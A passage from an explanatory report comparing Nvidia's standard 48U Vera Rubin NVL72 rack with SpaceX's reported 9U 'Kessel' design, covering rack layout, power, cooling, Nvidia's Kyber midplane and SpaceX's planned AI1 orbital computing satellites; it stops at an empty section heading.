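# SpaceX's Kessel and the standard Vera Rubin NVL72 rack: 72 GPUs in 9U instead of 48U

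## What fills the standard 48U rack

Nvidia sells the Vera Rubin NVL72 to data centers as a single computer in a rack 48 units tall. The rack holds 72 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic for artificial intelligence, and 36 CPUs, the general-purpose processors that feed them data. Reports from November 2026 describe a SpaceX version, code-named Kessel, with the same 72 GPUs in about 9 units. SpaceX plans to fly such computers on satellites, which must fit inside a rocket's nose and be light enough for the rocket to lift. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, described its space design as "denser and lighter than a traditional rack", R&D World reported.

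Much of the standard 48U rack holds no processors, which matters when judging how impressive the reduction to 9U is.

### Height, floor space and weight

A rack unit (U) is the standard measure of equipment height in a server rack. Dell's *PowerEdge XE9712 Spec Sheet* defines it as 44.45 mm, or 1.75 inches, so a 48U rack has 2.13 m of stacking height, and 9U is 0.40 m. Because the unit measures only height, two 9U machines can differ considerably in depth, and therefore in volume.

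The cabinet around those units is somewhat larger. *NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72*, the product page for Taiwanese manufacturer GIGABYTE's build of the system, lists a rack 600 mm wide, 1,200 mm deep and 2,300 mm tall, which covers 0.72 square metres of floor. Nvidia says the rack weighs roughly 4,000 pounds (about 1,800 kg), comparable to a pickup truck.

This rack design, which Nvidia calls Oberon, is part of the MGX family of standardized racks. It first shipped in 2024 with the GB200 NVL72, which used the earlier Blackwell GPUs, and its outline has changed little since. Nvidia said in 2025 that one footprint would serve both Blackwell and Vera Rubin, according to StorageReview's *NVIDIA Offers a Preview of What's Next for Gigawatt Scale AI Factories*, so documents on the older machine are a fair guide where those on the new one lack detail.

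### From top to bottom

*Case Study* (Norton, 2025), a conference talk by an Nvidia mechanical engineer, shows the layout of the older rack. Management switches and a block of power supplies sit at the top, followed by ten compute trays, nine switch trays, eight more compute trays and a second block of power supplies at the bottom. *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes the new system's layout as very similar. The following count also draws on GIGABYTE's parts list for the Vera Rubin version.

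| Part | Number | Height of each | Units | Job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute trays | 18 | 1U | 18 | Hold 4 GPUs and 2 CPUs each |
| NVLink switch trays | 9 | 1U | 9 | Pass data between the GPUs |
| Power shelves | 4 | 3U | 12 | Turn the building's alternating current into direct current |
| Management switches | 2 | 1U (usual size) | 2 | Let operators monitor and control the equipment |
| Remainder | – | – | 7 | Cabling, blank panels, customers' additions |
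| Total | | | 48 | |

Processors and switches thus take up 27U, or 56% of the height. This figure assumes that each switch tray is 1U high. GIGABYTE gives 1U for the compute tray but no height for the Vera Rubin switch tray, which carries twice as many switch chips as its predecessor. NVIDIA's *Hardware* documentation confirms that the predecessor was 1U. The new tray is probably 1U too, since nine 2U trays would bring the equipment's total height to 50U, two more than the rack has.

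Subtracting the listed equipment from 48U leaves seven units that appear to be spare. The parts list includes nothing else to fill them, though Nvidia mentions leak containment trays among the standard rack components, and a buyer can add network gear.

The GPUs and CPUs take up only part of each compute tray. Chu and colleagues explain that the rear holds two boards, each with two GPUs and one CPU. The front half holds eight network cards, storage drives, a data-handling processor, a power distribution board and the management electronics. The network cards connect the rack to other racks at 800 gigabits per second each. Traffic among the 72 GPUs bypasses these cards and leaves through the back of the tray.

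### How the GPUs become one machine

A large AI model does not fit in the 288 gigabytes of memory on one Rubin GPU, so operators split it across many. The GPUs then have to exchange intermediate results continually, and a slow connection would leave them idle. NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between GPUs, lets all 72 work as though they were a single GPU with 20.7 terabytes of memory.

The rack's nine switch trays hold four switch chips each, for a total of 36. Each GPU has 36 NVLink connections, one to each switch chip, so it can reach any other GPU through a single switch chip and spread its traffic over all 36 at once.

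Connecting each of the 72 GPUs to each of the 36 switch chips takes 72 × 36 = 2,592 lines. According to Chu and colleagues, each line uses two pairs of copper conductors, so the rack needs 5,184 pairs. This is close to Nvidia's figure of 5,000 copper cables, which have a total length of more than two miles. The cables sit in four cartridges at the back of the rack, which together form the spine. When a technician pushes a tray in from the front, connectors at its rear plug into the spine.

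The cables in the spine average only about 65 cm, and the engineers had reasons to keep them short. Doubling the speed of the previous generation by conventional means would have required ten thousand cables, and five thousand had already caused failures. Nvidia instead sends signals in both directions over the same pair simultaneously. Each receiver subtracts a copy of what its own end is transmitting, leaving the signal from the far end. Chu and colleagues point out that a slight error in the timing of that copy can bring the link down. Signals also weaken and distort with distance, so it makes sense to put the switch trays in the middle of the stack. The longest run, from the top compute tray to the lowest switch tray, spans about 80 cm of rack height. With all the switches at one end, it would span nearly 1.2 m.

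Nvidia has revised the link speed downward. A June 2026 data sheet gives 3.6 terabytes per second for each GPU and 260 for the rack, while Nvidia's current specification table gives 3 and 216. Both list the same GPU and switch counts.

### From the grid to the chip

A data center supplies the rack with three-phase alternating current at 415 to 480 volts, but the chips run on direct current at about 1 volt. The conversion takes several steps, starting in the power shelves.

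Flex's *Power shelf for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026), a supplier's data sheet, describes a 3U shelf with six removable power supplies of 18.4 kW each, for a maximum of 110 kW. It supplies direct current at 52 volts under full load. (Chu and colleagues round this to 50 volts, and GIGABYTE lists 54, the voltage with no load.) The shelves feed the busbar, a thick copper conductor that runs up the back of the rack, and each tray clips onto it. At 220 kW and 52 volts, the busbar carries about 4,200 amperes. Nvidia rates it for up to 5,000 amperes and cools it with liquid.

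Inside the tray, the voltage drops twice more, to 12 volts and then to about 1 volt. The designers placed these conversions as close to the processors as they could to limit resistive loss, which grows with the square of the current. A board with two GPUs and a CPU draws 4,800 watts, which takes 96 amperes at 50 volts and 400 amperes at 12 volts, so the same conductor would waste about 17 times as much power at 12 volts.

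Four shelves can deliver 440 kW, about twice what the rack draws, so that the computer keeps running when a shelf or a supply line fails. Chu and colleagues call this arrangement N+1, meaning one shelf more than the load requires, but at their own figure of 220 kW, two shelves are enough and the other two are spare. NVIDIA's *Key Components of DGX SuperPOD* describes a smaller Rubin system with the same four shelves, and accordingly calls the arrangement N+N and gives its capacity as 220 kW. On that reading, the spare shelves take up 6U of the rack's height.

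The power supplies also contain capacitors that store energy to absorb swings in power demand. AI workloads start and stop abruptly across all the GPUs together, which can strain a building's electrical system and the grid. Nvidia gives the storage as 400 joules per GPU, and Flex gives it as more than 1,200 joules per power supply. With 72 GPUs and 24 supplies, both figures come to about 28,800 joules, so they evidently describe the same capacitors. At 200 kW, this would run the rack for about a seventh of a second, which is only long enough to smooth brief swings.

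The rack's power draw depends on a software setting. In Nvidia's Max-P mode, meant for the greatest performance, each GPU may use up to 2,300 watts. In Max-Q, meant for the most computation per watt, the limit is 1,800 watts. Nvidia's specification table doesn't list total power for the rack, so the totals come from analysts and manufacturers. Chu and colleagues give a range of 180 to 220 kW. The 500-watt difference between the two GPU limits adds up to 36 kW across 72 GPUs, which accounts for nearly all of that 40 kW range. Chu and colleagues also say that Max-P raises the rack's consumption by 20% and its performance by much less.

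Manufacturers plan for slightly more. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling at 227 kW per rack, and GIGABYTE's page for eight-rack clusters allows up to 240 kW. The low end can be estimated indirectly from Nvidia's own table, which fits 40,000 Rubin GPUs into a 100-megawatt data center. That is 2.5 kW per GPU, or 180 kW for every 72, including the building's overheads. About 180 kW in Max-Q and 220 to 240 kW in Max-P are reasonable working figures.

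### How the heat gets out

Nearly all of this electricity becomes heat, and liquid carries the heat out of the trays. A coolant distribution unit, a cabinet of pumps and heat exchangers outside the rack, keeps the building's fluid loop separate from the loop that runs through the computers. The computer loop usually contains purified water or a mixture of water and propylene glycol.

Coolant from the second loop rises through vertical pipes at the back of the rack and enters each compute tray at the left rear through a quick-disconnect valve. A manifold in the middle of the tray divides the flow among cold plates, metal blocks that lie against the chips. In the plates over the GPUs, the coolant runs through channels spaced a tenth of a millimetre apart, which provide a large surface for absorbing heat. The coolant then returns to the manifold and leaves at the right rear. The new compute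 trays have no fans, whereas those of the previous generation still shed about 15% of their heat to air.

Nvidia permits the coolant to enter the rack at 45°C. The temperature is this high so that, in many climates, outdoor air can cool the water enough without refrigeration compressors. In Nvidia's reference layout, the building supplies water at 41°C, and the distribution unit sends coolant to the racks at 45°C.

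Chu and colleagues expect the coolant to leave the rack at no more than about 65°C. A kilogram of water absorbs about 84 kilojoules as it warms from the inlet temperature to 65°C, so a 220 kW rack needs about 2.6 litres per second. A smaller temperature rise would require a higher flow rate.

The power shelves are a partial exception. Nvidia says its MGX racks can run entirely on liquid cooling, but the shelf Flex sells for the NVL72 has variable-speed fans that draw room air from front to back, and that air must be 40°C or cooler.

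### Parts that serve the building

The power shelves have a stage that converts alternating current to direct current only because utilities deliver alternating current. Solar panels produce direct current, so a satellite doesn't need this stage. It still needs a converter to bring the panels' voltage to the about 50 volts that the trays accept, but that converter need not be a 12U stack of hot-swappable boxes with fans.

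Another share of the rack is there for technicians, much of it in small items that the unit count does not capture. Trays slide on rails and have latches and handles. Quick disconnects let someone pull a tray without draining the coolant loop. Nvidia designed the switch trays so that staff can replace one while the rest of the rack keeps working, and it advertises an assembly time of five minutes for a compute tray, down from nearly two hours. Nobody will do this work in orbit, and a satellite also doesn't need the 19-inch width that lets the rack fit standard aisles and shipping crates. The two management switches are a less clear case, because a satellite's operators also need to monitor and restart the machine, but they are unlikely to use a pair of standard data center switches for it.

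Facility water has the opposite effect, because the pumps and heat exchangers stand outside the rack and the cooling towers or dry coolers stand outside the building. The 48U therefore include almost none of the equipment that finally gets rid of the heat. A satellite has to carry that equipment itself. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceXAI will deploy standalone Nvidia Vera CPUs for Grok's agentic workloads* lists radiators in place of facility water among the changes that an orbital NVL72 requires, along with protection against radiation and launch vibration. Comparing 9U with 48U thus doesn't consistently favor either machine, since the 48U figure includes power conversion that a spacecraft can house elsewhere, and both figures may leave out the cooling plant.

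Removing the power shelves, management switches and spare slots reduces the rack from 48U to 27U of trays, a stack 1.2 m high. That is still three times the reported height of Kessel, which keeps all nine switch trays, according to Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX develops its own ‘Kessel’ rack-scale system featuring 72 Nvidia Rubin GPUs*. To get from 27U to 9U, SpaceX has to arrange the trays in something other than a single stack. The standard rack's spine prevents this because its cables run up the back of one stack. Kessel replaces these cables with a midplane, a rigid circuit board between the compute trays and the switch trays.

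## Replacing the cables with a circuit board: Kyber, 2025 to July 2026

The idea behind Kessel's midplane comes from Kyber, Nvidia's planned successor to the Oberon rack. Kyber has 144 GPU packages instead of 72, and Nvidia first showed a prototype in March 2025 at GTC, its annual conference. SemiAnalysis has called Kessel a "mini Kyber", according to *曝SpaceX探索服务器机架层“去英伟达化”* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

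Nvidia designed Kyber for data centers, to link more GPUs with copper. ServeTheHome's *The NVIDIA Rubin NVL576 Kyber Midplane is Huge* explains that copper links work only over short distances, but use much less power than optical links and are more reliable. Packing the GPUs closer together allows copper to connect more of them.

### How a midplane saves space

In the standard rack, compute trays and switch trays share one stack, so every switch tray makes the stack taller. A midplane has connectors on both faces, so compute blades can plug in from the front and switch blades from behind. The switches then take up depth instead of height. This change alone would reduce the standard NVL72's trays from 27U to 18U, if the rack were deep enough for both kinds.

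Kyber also stands the blades on edge, up to 18 in each chassis, an arrangement Nvidia compares to books on a shelf. The blades take up the same volume, but the chassis is now only as tall as one blade is wide, however many it holds. Eighteen trays, each 1U thick and the standard 19 inches wide, make a stack 80 cm high. On edge, they would make a row 80 cm wide and a little under half a metre tall. The Oberon cabinet is only 60 cm wide, so a row of 18 needs slimmer blades or a wider cabinet.

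Cable bundles take up depth behind the trays, and each cable needs room to curve from one tray's height to another's without bending sharply enough to damage its conductors. Technicians also need space for their hands or tools when they replace a bundle. In a circuit board, the conductors are flat copper traces that can change direction within a fraction of a millimetre, and nobody has to reach them, so the connection between blades needs only the thickness of the board and the connectors on its two faces.

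ServeTheHome notes that blade servers have used midplanes for many years, usually with holes for cooling air that leave less room for connectors. Liquid cools all of Kyber, so its midplane needs no such holes.

The rack still contains cables, although Nvidia calls this midplane cable-free. In *Nvidia*, a SemiAnalysis report on GTC 2026, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe copper cables that run inside each switch blade from the switch chips to the connectors at the blade's edge. That distance is too long for traces on a board. The switch chips also sit further from the midplane to leave space for the cables, so the switch blades take up some of the depth that the midplane saves.

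Part of Kyber's density comes from moving equipment out of the rack, not from the midplane. The 2025 prototype moved fans and power supplies out of the rack, and a second cabinet beside it handled power and cooling. Oberon gives 12U to power shelves, so comparing the two by GPUs per rack is slightly unfair.

### Why Kyber has 144 GPUs in some accounts and 576 in others

A GPU package is the finished component that manufacturers mount on a circuit board, and it can contain several dies, which are separate pieces of silicon. Nvidia designed Kyber for a later GPU, Rubin Ultra, which was to have four compute dies per package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia demonstrates Rubin Ultra tray, the world's first AI GPU*. In 2025 Nvidia counted each die as a GPU, so it called a rack with 144 packages NVL576 (144 × 4 = 576). Nvidia has since gone back to counting packages, which makes the same rack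 NVL144.

The change also affected the Oberon rack. Each Rubin package has two dies, and SemiAnalysis' *Another Giant Leap* lists the system with 72 of them under its old name, VR200 NVL144. This is the machine Nvidia now sells as the Vera Rubin NVL72. Nvidia then reused the name NVL576 for a third system, so two of these names have each meant two different machines:

| Name | Earlier meaning | Current meaning |
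|---|---|---|
| NVL144 | One Oberon rack: 72 packages, 144 dies | One Kyber rack: 144 packages |
| NVL576 | One Kyber rack: 144 packages, 576 dies | Eight Oberon racks with optical links: 576 packages |

Some descriptions still mix old and new figures. Nvidia edited its October 2025 description to use the name NVL72 for the Oberon system, but left Kyber's GPU count at 576. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (2026) describes Kyber's midplane as connecting eight Oberon racks, which confuses Kyber with the current NVL576.

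Nvidia rearranged the rack but kept the number of packages at 144. According to Patel and colleagues, the 2025 prototype had four chassis, each with 18 blades of two packages. The version at GTC in March 2026 had two chassis, each with 18 blades of four packages. SemiAnalysis reported in July 2026 that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die Rubin Ultra and kept a two-die version. If so, a Kyber rack would contain 288 dies, and the figure of 576 would be wrong by either method of counting.

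### What has to cross the board

According to Patel and colleagues, each GPU uses 72 pairs of conductors for NVLink, and each pair carries 200 gigabits per second in both directions at once. A chassis has 72 GPUs and one midplane, so the midplane carries 72 × 72 = 5,184 pairs, the same number as the spine of a standard NVL72.

The other side holds 12 switch blades with six switch chips each. Every switch blade plugs into both of the rack's midplanes, which joins the two chassis into one network. Each of the 18 compute blades in a chassis must therefore connect to all 12 switch blades, which requires 216 routes of 24 pairs each.

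Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, estimated the number of pins from photographs of the 2025 prototype. He counted 72 connector housings on the side of a midplane facing the compute blades, in 18 columns and four rows, each with what appeared to be 152 pins. That makes 10,944 pins per face, or about 87,500 across both faces of the prototype's four midplanes. The estimates are plausible because two pins make a pair, so one face would have room for 5,472 pairs. Lockwood also worried about bent pins, even though the midplane has guides that line up the blades.

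The difficulty is getting each pair to the right place. In the Kyber prototype, the compute blades and switch blades both stand upright. A compute blade at the far left has to reach a switch blade at the far right, so its pairs must run sideways inside the board. If the switch blades lay flat behind the upright compute blades, every compute blade would cross every switch blade at one point, and the two could connect directly there. Lockwood gives the Cray EX supercomputer as an example of this arrangement, which needs no midplane.

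Accounts differ on whether the switch blades are turned 90 degrees from the compute blades. Nvidia calls the board an "orthogonal backplane", and in *SemiAnalysis再度盘前爆料：英伟达Kyber NVL144机架延迟超12个月*, 龙 describes a 90-degree connection between compute and switch trays. The March 2026 switch blades are twice as tall as the prototype's and reach both midplanes, which fits Lockwood's description better. If Nvidia turns the switch blades in the final version, the board will need less sideways wiring.

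Two traces cannot cross in the same layer without touching, so designers put crossing routes in different layers. They also place grounded copper layers between the signal layers to limit interference. As a rough guide, if half the layers of a 78-layer board carried signals, each of those 39 layers would hold about 130 pairs.

Every added layer is another chance for a defect. If, for illustration, each layer came out right 99% of the time, fewer than half of 78-layer boards and only about a fifth of 156-layer boards would be free of faults. A fault in the spine affects one of four replaceable cartridges, whereas a fault deep inside a midplane can ruin the whole board.

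### How the signal weakens

A signal weakens in a circuit board for two main reasons. At high frequencies, current flows near the surface of the copper, where roughness raises the resistance. The insulation around the copper also absorbs some of the signal's energy. To reduce these losses, manufacturers use very smooth copper foil and special glass fabrics, which are expensive and scarce. *Rubin’s Cableless Architecture and ASIC High-Layer HDI Designs Push PCBs to the* (2025), a press release from the market research firm TrendForce, puts the yield loss from moving to higher grades of foil at about 50%.

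The traces must also be extremely uniform. Tom's Hardware, drawing on trade analyses, describes a board of nearly one square metre with traces no more than 25 micrometres apart. Each trace's impedance, its opposition to a fast signal, has to stay within 5% of its target. Where impedance changes abruptly, part of the signal reflects back along the trace and interferes with the signals that follow.

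龙 reports that a cabled Kyber would need more than 20,000 cables, weigh over 30% more and suffer severe signal loss. The cable count looks high, because 144 GPUs at 72 pairs each need 10,368 pairs. They would need 20,736 only if each pair carried signals one way. Signal loss is also a doubtful general argument for boards, because Nvidia uses cables inside the switch blades for connections that would be too long as traces. The stronger case for the midplane is that it saves space, weight and assembly work.

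### 78, 104 or 156 layers

Published layer counts for the midplane range from 78 to 156. In November 2025 TrendForce gave "up to 104 layers", but that figure covers several kinds of board in Nvidia's Rubin servers. It may not refer to Kyber's midplane, since the compute tray of the standard NVL72 contains a smaller board that Nvidia also calls a midplane. In July 2026 both 龙 and Tom's Hardware gave 78 layers, made by pressing together three 26-layer sections. In November 2026 IT之家, reporting on a SemiAnalysis post, gave 156 layers for the earlier Kyber plan.

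The last two figures could be for different versions of the board. Patel and colleagues wrote in March that Nvidia would redo the prototype design for Rubin Ultra, so a revision is likely. But 156 is twice 78, and the July and November accounts both specify the same grade of board material, M9. The larger number could therefore refer to two 78-layer boards bonded together, or to the total for the rack's two midplanes. None of these accounts explains the difference. It affects how ambitious Kessel looks, because its board reportedly has 84 layers, which is slightly more than 78 but about half of 156.

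### The reported delay

On 5 July 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote on X that Kyber had slipped by more than 12 months, to 2028. Nvidia had planned it for the second half of 2027. SemiAnalysis blamed the midplane, which it said "remains challenging from a manufacturability standpoint" (quoted in The Next Web's *Nvidia’s Kyber AI rack slips to 2028*).

Nvidia told Tom's Hardware the next day, "Our roadmap is intact." It didn't answer follow-up questions, so it's unclear whether the statement referred to the original schedule or one already revised. Li (2026), in *PCB midplane snags cast doubt on Nvidia's Kyber rack timeline*, described the response on 10 July as a denial of the delay.

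The news coverage adds little independent support for the claim because it all relies on the same SemiAnalysis posts. An earlier report, however, suggested that the board was unfinished. In March 2026, GMT8 Press' *Guo Mingxi* (2026) reported that, according to the supply-chain analyst Ming-Chi Kuo (also transliterated as Guo Mingxi), Nvidia had begun testing a newer board material, M10, for the orthogonal backplane. Mass production would follow in the second half of 2027 if the tests went to plan, leaving almost no slack before Kyber's planned release. This makes a delay to 2028 more plausible but doesn't establish it.

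SemiAnalysis also reported that Nvidia had tried to avoid the midplane problem with NVL72x2, a system of two Oberon racks placed back to back and joined by copper. Cloud companies objected to its "odd design and heavy operational burden", and Nvidia cancelled it. SemiAnalysis expects Nvidia to sell many more Oberon racks instead. The reported delay doesn't affect the current Vera Rubin NVL72.

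## A satellite designed around one rack: June to August 2026

SpaceX wants a compact rack because it plans to launch one on each satellite of Starmind, a proposed fleet of orbiting AI computers. Its first satellite design, AI1, could power a rack of the older Blackwell generation. Within two months, SpaceX had raised the design's power to suit the Vera Rubin NVL72 and brought in Nvidia to help design the computer.

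The case for computing in orbit is based on electricity. SpaceX's project web page, *STARMIND*, describes satellites as the fastest way to add computing capacity when new power sources on Earth are hard to find. In a suitable orbit, solar panels get almost constant sunlight and need no land or grid connection.

### The June design

SpaceX presented AI1 on 8 June 2026 in a 30-minute video, three days before the planned pricing of its initial public offering.

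| Feature | AI1 as presented in June |
|---|---|
| Power for computing | 120 kW average, 150 kW peak |
| Span, unfolded | 70 m |
| Height, unfolded | 20 m |
| Radiators | Up to 110 square metres, liquid-filled |
| "Vehicle efficiency" | 70 kW per ton |
| Orbit | Sun-synchronous, about 600 km up |
| Launch vehicle | Starship |

These figures appear on SpaceX's page, except the altitude and the radiator area, which come from Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*. The satellite's span is slightly greater than a Boeing 747-8's, but most of it is solar panel. The panels and radiators unfold in orbit. SpaceX's page doesn't give the size of the folded satellite or of the body that holds the computer.

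A sun-synchronous orbit passes near the poles, and its plane turns by about one degree a day to keep pace with the Earth's motion around the Sun. If the orbit follows the line between day and night, the satellite stays in sunlight nearly all the time. AI1 would send its results by laser to Starlink, SpaceX's existing fleet of internet satellites, which would relay them to the ground.

Musk compared the computing payload to one GB300 rack, the last Blackwell version of the Oberon design. Such a rack draws about 140 kW, which is below AI1's peak power but above its average, so the satellite could run one at full power only part of the time.

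SpaceX could instead have spread the GPUs over several smaller satellites. But NVLink's copper cables are far too short to join separate satellites, so GPUs that rely on them must be on the same one. The online analysis *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling* considers both approaches workable. It favors a single large satellite for inference (running a trained model to answer requests) when the GPUs must exchange data constantly, and clusters of small satellites for jobs that split into independent pieces. A single failure also does less harm to a cluster.

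The June design left SpaceX's choice of chip supplier open. The video mentioned Nvidia's GB300 and Rubin as well as chips in the class of Google's TPUs, according to *SpaceX Taps Nvidia Rubin GPUs for Starmind AI1 Satellite Compute* (2026), a blog post by Basenor, a company that sells Tesla accessories.

### More power for a newer rack

A full Vera Rubin NVL72 needs about 180 kW even in its power-saving Max-Q mode, but AI1, the June design, could supply 150 kW at peak. That would have been enough for only 60 of the 72 GPUs.

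On 16 July Musk announced on X that AI1 would peak at about 250 kW, with help from a battery, and average about 160 kW. Basenor's *SpaceX Starmind AI Satellite* (2026), which cites the post, says the purpose was to let the satellite host an NVL72 with all 72 Rubin GPUs.

The peak rose by two-thirds but the average by only one-third. Musk said this was because GPUs running inference around the clock average about two-thirds of their peak power. This closely fits the NVL72, since two-thirds of 240 kW, the top of the rack's range, is 160 kW. The solar panels then need to cover only the average, while the battery covers the busiest periods. This arrangement would suit model training less well, because training can keep GPUs near full power for days.

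The evidence for the revision is weaker than for the original figures. SpaceX's page still listed 120 and 150 kW in August. But the company's later statements that the satellite will carry an NVL72 make little sense with a 150 kW limit, unless it meant to run the machine well below its normal power.

More power probably also means a heavier satellite. Basenor's August table combines the new power figures with the June dimensions and radiator area. But Quartz (2026) put the total rating of the June solar panels at 150 kW, too little to sustain an average of 160 kW. SpaceX would have to enlarge the panels or get more power from each square metre, and add any battery capacity the 250 kW peak requires.

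### Nvidia joins the design

SpaceX announced on 4 August that it was designing AI1 with Nvidia and that each satellite would carry Rubin GPUs and Vera CPUs, as Constellation Research's *SpaceX’s Q2 takeaways* reported. On an earnings call the same day, Musk described the satellite as "essentially an optimized Vera Rubin NVL72 computer", according to SpaceX's transcript (2026).

Musk also said that SpaceX had decided to build exclusively on Nvidia hardware. This seems to conflict with the Starmind page, where SpaceX still offered to carry computing modules from any provider and described plans to make its own AI chips with Tesla. The two are compatible if the first satellites use Nvidia's chips and later ones may use others.

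SpaceX intends to use the new computer on the ground as well. Musk called it a "radical simplification" of the normal rack and said it would cost less. Using it in both places could let SpaceX spread the cost of development over many more machines and find faults in a data center, where technicians can repair them. In his prepared remarks, Musk didn't give the computer's size, weight or price, or explain how it would differ from the standard rack.

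A press release from NVIDIA (2026) followed on 24 August. Most of it concerned a separate order of Vera CPUs for Grok, SpaceX's AI model, but NVIDIA also confirmed that the first-generation satellite would be based on an "optimized" NVL72. The company said that the limits on power, heat, bandwidth, reliability and physical integration are very different in orbit. It planned to adapt the machine to these limits while keeping the same basic architecture and software, which should let developers move programs from a data center to a satellite with little rewriting. NVIDIA did not define "optimized" or say how much smaller or lighter the orbital version would be.

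### When the first satellites are to fly

A first launch in 2027 remains the plan, but sources differ on when in the year it would come:

| Source | Date of statement | Schedule |
|---|---|---|
| Basenor | July and August 2026 | Prototypes in early 2027, volume production in late 2027 |
| Musk, on the earnings call | 4 August 2026 | First launches "next year" |
| Starmind web page | August 2026 | Thousands of satellites, starting as soon as late 2027 |
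| Nvidia's press release | 24 August 2026 | No date |

In late August, Open Magazine's *SpaceX-Nvidia Orbital AI Supercomputer* (2026) put the first launch in late 2027. In December, after Nvidia had announced the space version of the computer, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth* (Udinmwen, 2026) still gave 2027. A fourth-quarter launch would fit most of these statements, but SpaceX itself has firmly committed only to the year. The early 2027 date may refer to test satellites that SpaceX would fly before starting mass production.

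The schedule also depends on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still developing. In August, SpaceX's president, Gwynne Shotwell, listed reaching orbit among the near-term goals for the current version of Starship. Musk said the next flight would be the first to carry Starlink satellites to their working orbit. Basenor expects each Starship to carry 30 to 50 AI1 satellites.

In January 2026, SpaceX asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses American satellites, for permission to launch up to a million satellites. The FCC has conditionally approved part of the plan, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA and SpaceX Plan Vera Rubin Platform for Starmind Satellites* (2026).

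Launching one satellite in 2027 is much easier than meeting SpaceX's target for that year, which Basenor gives as one gigawatt of computing in orbit. The target looks out of reach, because volume production will start in late 2027 at the earliest and a gigawatt takes 4,000 satellites and at least 80 Starship launches, even if each satellite counts at its 250 kW peak. At 70 kW per ton, the satellites would weigh about 14,300 tons, nearly six times the 2,500 tons that Musk says Falcon rockets now carry to orbit in a year.

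### What 70 kW per ton leaves for the computer

The stated 70 kW per ton gives a rough estimate of the satellite's mass. Dividing the June power figures by 70 gives 1.7 tons for the 120 kW average and 2.1 tons for the 150 kW peak. A standard Vera Rubin NVL72 rack weighs about 1.8 tons, so it would take up most or all of that:

| Power figure | Satellite mass at 70 kW per ton | Share taken by a standard rack | Left for everything else |
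|---|---|---|---|
| June average, 120 kW | 1.71 tons | 105% | Nothing |
| June peak, 150 kW | 2.14 tons | 84% | 0.34 tons |
| July average, 160 kW | 2.29 tons | 79% | 0.49 tons |
| July peak, 250 kW | 3.57 tons | 50% | 1.77 tons |

"Everything else" includes the solar panels, radiators, coolant, pumps, battery, lasers, thrusters and frame. In the June peak case, these could weigh no more than 340 kg in total. Quartz's figures for the panels imply an area of 600 square metres, and the radiators add 110. Even if every other part weighed nothing, the panels and radiators would have to average less than half a kilogram per square metre.

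The June rows are somewhat unfair to SpaceX because it had sized that version of the satellite for a GB300 rack. The July rows match the right computer to the right power supply, but they use the ratio of 70 kW per ton from before the revision, and SpaceX has not confirmed that it still applies. If the satellite stayed at 2.14 tons when its peak power rose to 250 kW, the ratio is now 117 kW per ton.

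SpaceX also hasn't said exactly what the 70 kW per ton covers. The power could be the peak, the average or the output of the solar panels. The label "vehicle efficiency" suggests that the mass is the whole satellite's, but it may leave out propellant, or even the computer if SpaceX counts it as cargo. Leaving out the computer would change the result most. A 2.1-ton satellite carrying a separate 1.8-ton rack would weigh 3.9 tons at launch, and the 70 kW per ton figure wouldn't limit the rack's weight.

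If Starship can lift about 100 tons, Basenor's estimate of 30 to 50 satellites per flight implies that each weighs roughly 2 to 3.3 tons. This fits the whole-satellite reading better, but the number per flight may depend on how many folded satellites fit in the cargo bay rather than on their weight.

On any of these readings, a lighter computer lets SpaceX launch more of them per rocket, and much of the rack's weight can be removed. *Satellite GPU Capacity Scaling* cites an estimate of about 100 kg for an earlier NVL72, the GB200, stripped for space, but considers it too low because scaling up from Nvidia's eight-GPU boards gives about 288 kg. Both figures are rough, and a working computer also needs cold plates, power converters and something to hold the boards in place. Even so, 288 kg is only about a sixth of the weight of the standard Vera Rubin rack. Most of the rest is probably in the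 cabinet, trays, power shelves, busbar, cables and cooling hardware, which leaves ample room to meet the target Nvidia announced in December of one-third of the mass.

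## The Kessel reports of November 2026

On 11 November 2026 SemiAnalysis wrote on X that SpaceX was developing Kessel for both data centers and orbit. SpaceX would keep Nvidia's chips but choose most of the other parts itself.

Nearly everything published about Kessel comes from that post. IT之家 and Tom's Hardware covered it the same day, as did the Chinese financial site 格隆汇 in *只买芯片不买整机！SpaceX能如愿“去英伟达化”吗？* (2026). On 12 November, the Chinese news agency 财联社 published *绕过英伟达采购其他周边组件！SpaceX据悉正在自研AI机架* (2026), and ServerNews published *SpaceX разрабатывает стоечную систему Kessel на базе NVIDIA VR200 NVL72* (2026), a Russian summary of the Tom's Hardware article. The Chinese and Russian articles add comments on manufacturing and cost, but cite no second source for the design and no confirmation from SpaceX or Nvidia.

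The report fits what was already public. Musk had promised a simpler rack for the ground and for orbit, and a post on X from 24 August, which Tom's Hardware reproduced, described a space-optimized NVL72 that SpaceX had designed with Nvidia for launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. A custom machine was therefore no surprise by November, but SemiAnalysis' post added details of how such a machine would work.

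### The same trays around one board

Kessel keeps the standard rack's 18 compute trays and nine switch trays. According to IT之家, SpaceX plans to mount them back to back on the two sides of a passive circuit board in the middle of the machine. A passive board has only conductors and connectors, with no chips.

The "mini Kyber" label is apt, but some accounts exaggerate the difference in size. 财联社 and ServerNews both compare Kessel with a Kyber of 576 GPUs, the old count of silicon dies, which makes Kessel look one-eighth the size. Kessel has half as many GPU packages as Kyber.

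Kessel most closely resembles half of a Kyber rack. Each of the two chassis in the March 2026 version of Kyber has its own midplane and 18 compute blades of four GPUs, which matches Kessel's 18 trays of four. Each GPU in Kessel needs 72 pairs of conductors, so a compute tray needs 288, or 32 to each of the nine switch trays. The 18 compute trays and nine switch trays are connected by 162 routes of 32 pairs each, for a total of 5,184 pairs, the same as on a single Kyber midplane.

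SpaceX avoids one of Kyber's difficulties because Kessel has only one midplane. Kyber's switch blades have to plug into two midplanes at once, so the two boards must line up precisely.

### Where the 9U figure comes from

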